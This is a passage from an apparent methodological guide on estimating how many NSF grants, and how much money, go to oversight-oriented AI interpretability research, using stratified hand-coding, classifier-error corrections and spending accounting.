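Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's error rates can differ widely depending on which model's answers it grades. He scored judges by recall plus specificity (the share of negative cases a judge gets right) minus 1, which gives a perfect judge 1 and a useless one 0. When Gemma 4 31B graded biology answers by two different models, it scored 0.53 on one model's answers and 0.18 on the other's. This score is the denominator of the correction, *r* − *f*, so a lower score makes the formula magnify any mistake in the error rates more. In Fiedler's simulations, using one model's error rates to correct another's results eventually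 gave worse comparisons than no correction at all. A comparison of American and British spending that used NSF error rates for both would run the same risk.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged grants

In the safer design, the analyst runs the classifier over the whole database, then has people code a random sample of the grants it flagged and another of the grants it didn't. This avoids relying on error rates measured elsewhere.

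Say the database has 4,000 AI grants, of which the classifier flags 400. Readers code 200 from each group and find that 60% of the flagged sample and 1% of the unflagged sample are on target. The estimate is

$$400 \times 0.60 + 3{,}600 \times 0.01 = 240 + 36 = 276 \text{ grants}$$

and the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{400^2 \times \frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + 3{,}600^2 \times \frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{200}} = 1.96\sqrt{192 + 642} \approx 57$$

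This is ordinary stratified sampling. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses the same weighted average to estimate prevalence, and *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the corresponding sum of variances. A bad classifier widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the estimate, because the readers' labels determine the share in each group.

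The unflagged group supplies only 36 of the 276 grants but 77% of the variance. Each unflagged abstract in the sample represents 18 grants, while each flagged one represents 2. Extra reading should therefore go mostly to the unflagged group, although analysts are naturally more interested in what the classifier found. (The margin above ignores the fact that the readers have already seen half of the flagged grants. Allowing for this lowers it to 52. Coding the other 200 flagged grants would bring it down to 48, while coding 200 more unflagged ones would bring it down to 38.)

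Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, used a similar design on a much larger scale to estimate how many Texas police crash reports mention a pregnant person. A keyword screen flagged 6,840 of about 5 million reports, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of those. The model also read 499,306 of the unflagged reports, and people checked every one it marked as positive or borderline. The final estimate was 5,467 reports, with an interval of 5,306 to 5,577. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only within the flagged group, where 78% of reports mentioned a pregnant person. They considered it invalid for the whole collection, where about one in a thousand did.

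Grant analysts can't expect such a narrow interval, because most reports that mention a pregnancy contain some form of "pregnant", and oversight has no equivalent word. Having a model read the unflagged group is still a good way to find more misses, but it doesn't replace having people read a random sample. Without that sample, no one would read an award that both the keyword query and the model missed.

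### Other ways to combine machine and human labels

Statisticians have been correcting cheap measurements with a few expensive ones for decades. Meertens and colleagues trace the basic scheme to a 1970 paper by Tenenbein, and *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) connects it to classical survey sampling. The best-known recent version is prediction-powered inference. In the notation of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), slightly simplified, it is

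$$\hat{\pi} = \lambda \times (\text{machine share}) + \text{average of } (\text{human label} - \lambda \times \text{machine label})$$

With *λ* set to 1, the method takes the raw share of grants that the classifier flags in the large unread collection and subtracts the classifier's average error, measured on a random hand-coded sample. In the database of 5,000 grants, a random sample of 500 would contain about 10 on-target grants, and the classifier would flag about 18. The average error is therefore 8/500, or 1.6 percentage points, and subtracting it turns the raw 3.56% into 1.96%. The estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the classifier is. Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the classifier, and a value in between can be chosen to minimize the margin of error.

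The choice of method matters considerably for a rare category. The table compares five ways to use 500 hand-coded abstracts from that database, based on the standard large-sample formulas.

| Use of the 500 hand-coded abstracts | 95% margin around the true 100 |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the classifier | ±61 |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen correction | ±84 |
| Random sample, prediction-powered with *λ* = 1 | ±67 |
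| Random sample, prediction-powered with the best *λ* (about 0.45) | ±50 |
| All 178 flagged grants and 322 random unflagged ones | ±34 |

Two of the corrections do worse than reporting only what the readers found. Lee and colleagues found the same on a chatbot benchmark, where none of the seven models they tested was accurate enough for a Rogan–Gladen estimate to have a lower variance than human labels alone. They still prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction when the base rate differs between the hand-coded collection and the one of interest, because the prediction-powered method is then biased. An analyst who draws the hand-coded sample from the same database avoids that problem, and the two-group design is clearly the best of the five.

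*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas and an R package for calculating in advance how many hand-coded labels a study needs. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping a language model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can affect how precise the corrected results are. This takes no extra work if the software provides the probabilities.

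These methods usually treat the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for a distinction this subtle. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) propose a correction for the common arrangement in which two people code a sample and an expert reviews part of it. Their method extends design-based supervised learning, which weights each hand-coded item by its known chance of selection. In their experiments, using the two coders' labels as well as the expert's reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's alone.

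The method requires that every hand-coded abstract have some chance of reaching the expert, including those on which the two coders agree. If a team sends the expert only the disagreements, it will never discover the cases where both coders made the same mistake. Sending a random tenth of the agreed abstracts as well would fix this, provided the team records the fraction and weights those labels accordingly.

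### Two hits in a hundred

The ±34 in the table is too narrow. The 322 unflagged abstracts would contain only one or two on-target grants, and the standard margin of error is unreliable with so few.

If a sample of 100 abstracts has 2 hits, the textbook formula gives a share of 2% plus or minus 2.7 points, a range that extends below zero. Wilson's interval, which suits small counts better, runs from roughly 0.5% to 7%. In a database of 4,000 grants, that means about 20 to 280 grants. Even a sample of 100 with no hits is compatible with a true share of 3%.

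The margin of 57 around 276 has the same flaw. The 2 hits among 200 unflagged grants are compatible with a share of 0.3% to 3.6%, or 10 to 129 grants. Combining Wilson intervals for the two groups gives a range of about 240 to 370, compared with 219 to 333 from the simple formula. The true number is unlikely to be much below the estimate but could easily be well above it. Free calculators, such as Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, produce suitable intervals for a single proportion.

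To narrow the range, the analyst can put near misses in a separate group and sample it heavily. This group would include abstracts to which a trained classifier gives a middling probability. If it contains most of the missed awards, the remaining unflagged grants widen the range much less.

### From grants to money

Multiplying the number of grants by an average award is a poor way to estimate spending, since different kinds of research attract awards of different sizes. Schoeberl and Dohmen found that AI accounted for 23% of US government grants to companies but only 11% of the money. It's better to use the actual amount of each on-target award in the sample and scale up by group:

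$$\text{spending} = L + \frac{N_f}{n_f}\sum_{\text{flagged}} c_i a_i + \frac{N_u}{n_u}\sum_{\text{unflagged}} c_i a_i$$

*N* is the number of grants in a group, and *n* is the number of those that were coded. For each award, *a* is the amount and *c* is the fraction of that amount that counts as oversight. *L* covers very large awards, which need separate treatment.

Published estimates offer little guidance on most of the accounting choices below, so these rules are proposals.

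The analyst should take out every award above some threshold, perhaps $2 million, before sampling the unflagged abstracts. Readers then code all of these large awards, and each counts once, at its own value. Each sampled abstract represents 18 grants, so a $9 million research platform left in the sampling pool and coded as oversight would add $162 million to the estimate if it were drawn and nothing if it weren't. The report should list the large awards by name so that a reader who disagrees about one can subtract it.

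Even without very large awards, total spending is harder to estimate than the number of grants. If on-target awards average $600,000 and their standard deviation is just as large, the 276 grants are worth about $166 million, give or take $52 million. That margin is 31% of the total, compared with 21% for the count. The simplest way to get an interval for spending is the bootstrap, in which a program redraws the coded sample at random thousands of times, with replacement and within each group, and recalculates the total each time. The bootstrap wrongly shows no uncertainty for a group with no hits, because every redraw of that group gives zero. Rafe and Das had this problem because their sample contained no false positives, so they drew the false-positive rate from a probability distribution instead.

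Schoeberl and Dohmen assigned each grant's full amount to its starting year and converted it to 2023 dollars. This is the right rule for measuring what a government has committed. To estimate annual spending, the analyst should spread the amount over the award's duration, so Ziyu Yao's five-year grant of $674,100 counts as about $135,000 a year. The search must then include grants that began before the period, because they may still be paying out during it. The same rule must apply to the total for all AI awards, or the percentage will compare commitments with spending. The analyst must also be consistent in which of NSF's two amounts to use. The expected total suits an estimate of commitments, but some of that money may never be paid.

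When NSF splits a project between several universities, the total should include all the awards, but the sample should count their duplicate abstracts as one case. The analyst can group the records by title and abstract before sampling, code each group's abstract once, and add up the amounts. Press releases are a risky source for these amounts because a university may announce the whole project's budget as its own. Similarly, if a government pays into a research fund that then makes grants, the analyst should count only one of the two payments.

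A $1 million project labelled "both" can count as $1 million of oversight and $1 million of explainability (whole credit), or as $500,000 of each (fractional credit). Whole credit shows how much money went to projects that include oversight, but an analyst who adds the two totals will count the $1 million twice. Fractional credit avoids the double counting, but the fraction is made up, since abstracts don't say how a team divides its budget. A report that uses half should say that this is a convention.

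### A low, a central and a high figure

No single treatment of "both" and "cannot tell" awards is clearly right, so the analyst should publish three totals. The low figure includes only awards labelled as oversight-oriented interpretability. The high figure adds the full value of awards labelled "both" or "cannot tell". The central figure adds half the value of the "both" awards, and counts the same share of the "cannot tell" awards as counts as oversight among the on-topic awards with a clear label.

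In this invented example, in millions of dollars, that share is (120 + 10) / 320, or about 41%.

| Label | Total | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-oriented interpretability | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Cannot tell | 30 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Explainability or other purpose | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **350** | **120** | **142** | **170** |

The central figure assumes that projects with vague abstracts have the same mix of purposes as projects with clear ones. That may be wrong, because a team with a definite plan to catch deceptive models has every reason to mention it, in which case 12 is too high. The assumption is especially weak for a single huge award such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, which is better left out of the central figure and shown on its own line. The Federation of American Scientists set a modest precedent by reporting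 one share for primary aims and a higher share that included partial aims.

The spread from $120 million to $170 million reflects disagreement about what to count, and reading more abstracts won't shrink it much unless it turns up missing facts. Sampling error is separate, so each of the three totals needs its own 95% interval. A report can give both ranges, as in "$142 million (sampling interval $105–195 million; $120–170 million depending on the treatment of unclear awards)" (the limits are invented for illustration). If the two were merged into one wide range, a funder couldn't tell whether narrowing it would take more coding or clearer abstracts.

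The labels should be public too, in a file with one row per hand-coded award. Each row needs the award number, the amount used, the sampling group and its weight, both readers' original labels, the final label and the phrase that decided it. If the final label is "cannot tell", the row should give the missing fact instead of a phrase. Someone who thinks that backdoors belong to security, or that LawZero's readable messages aren't model internals, can then change those labels and use the weights to recalculate the total in an afternoon.
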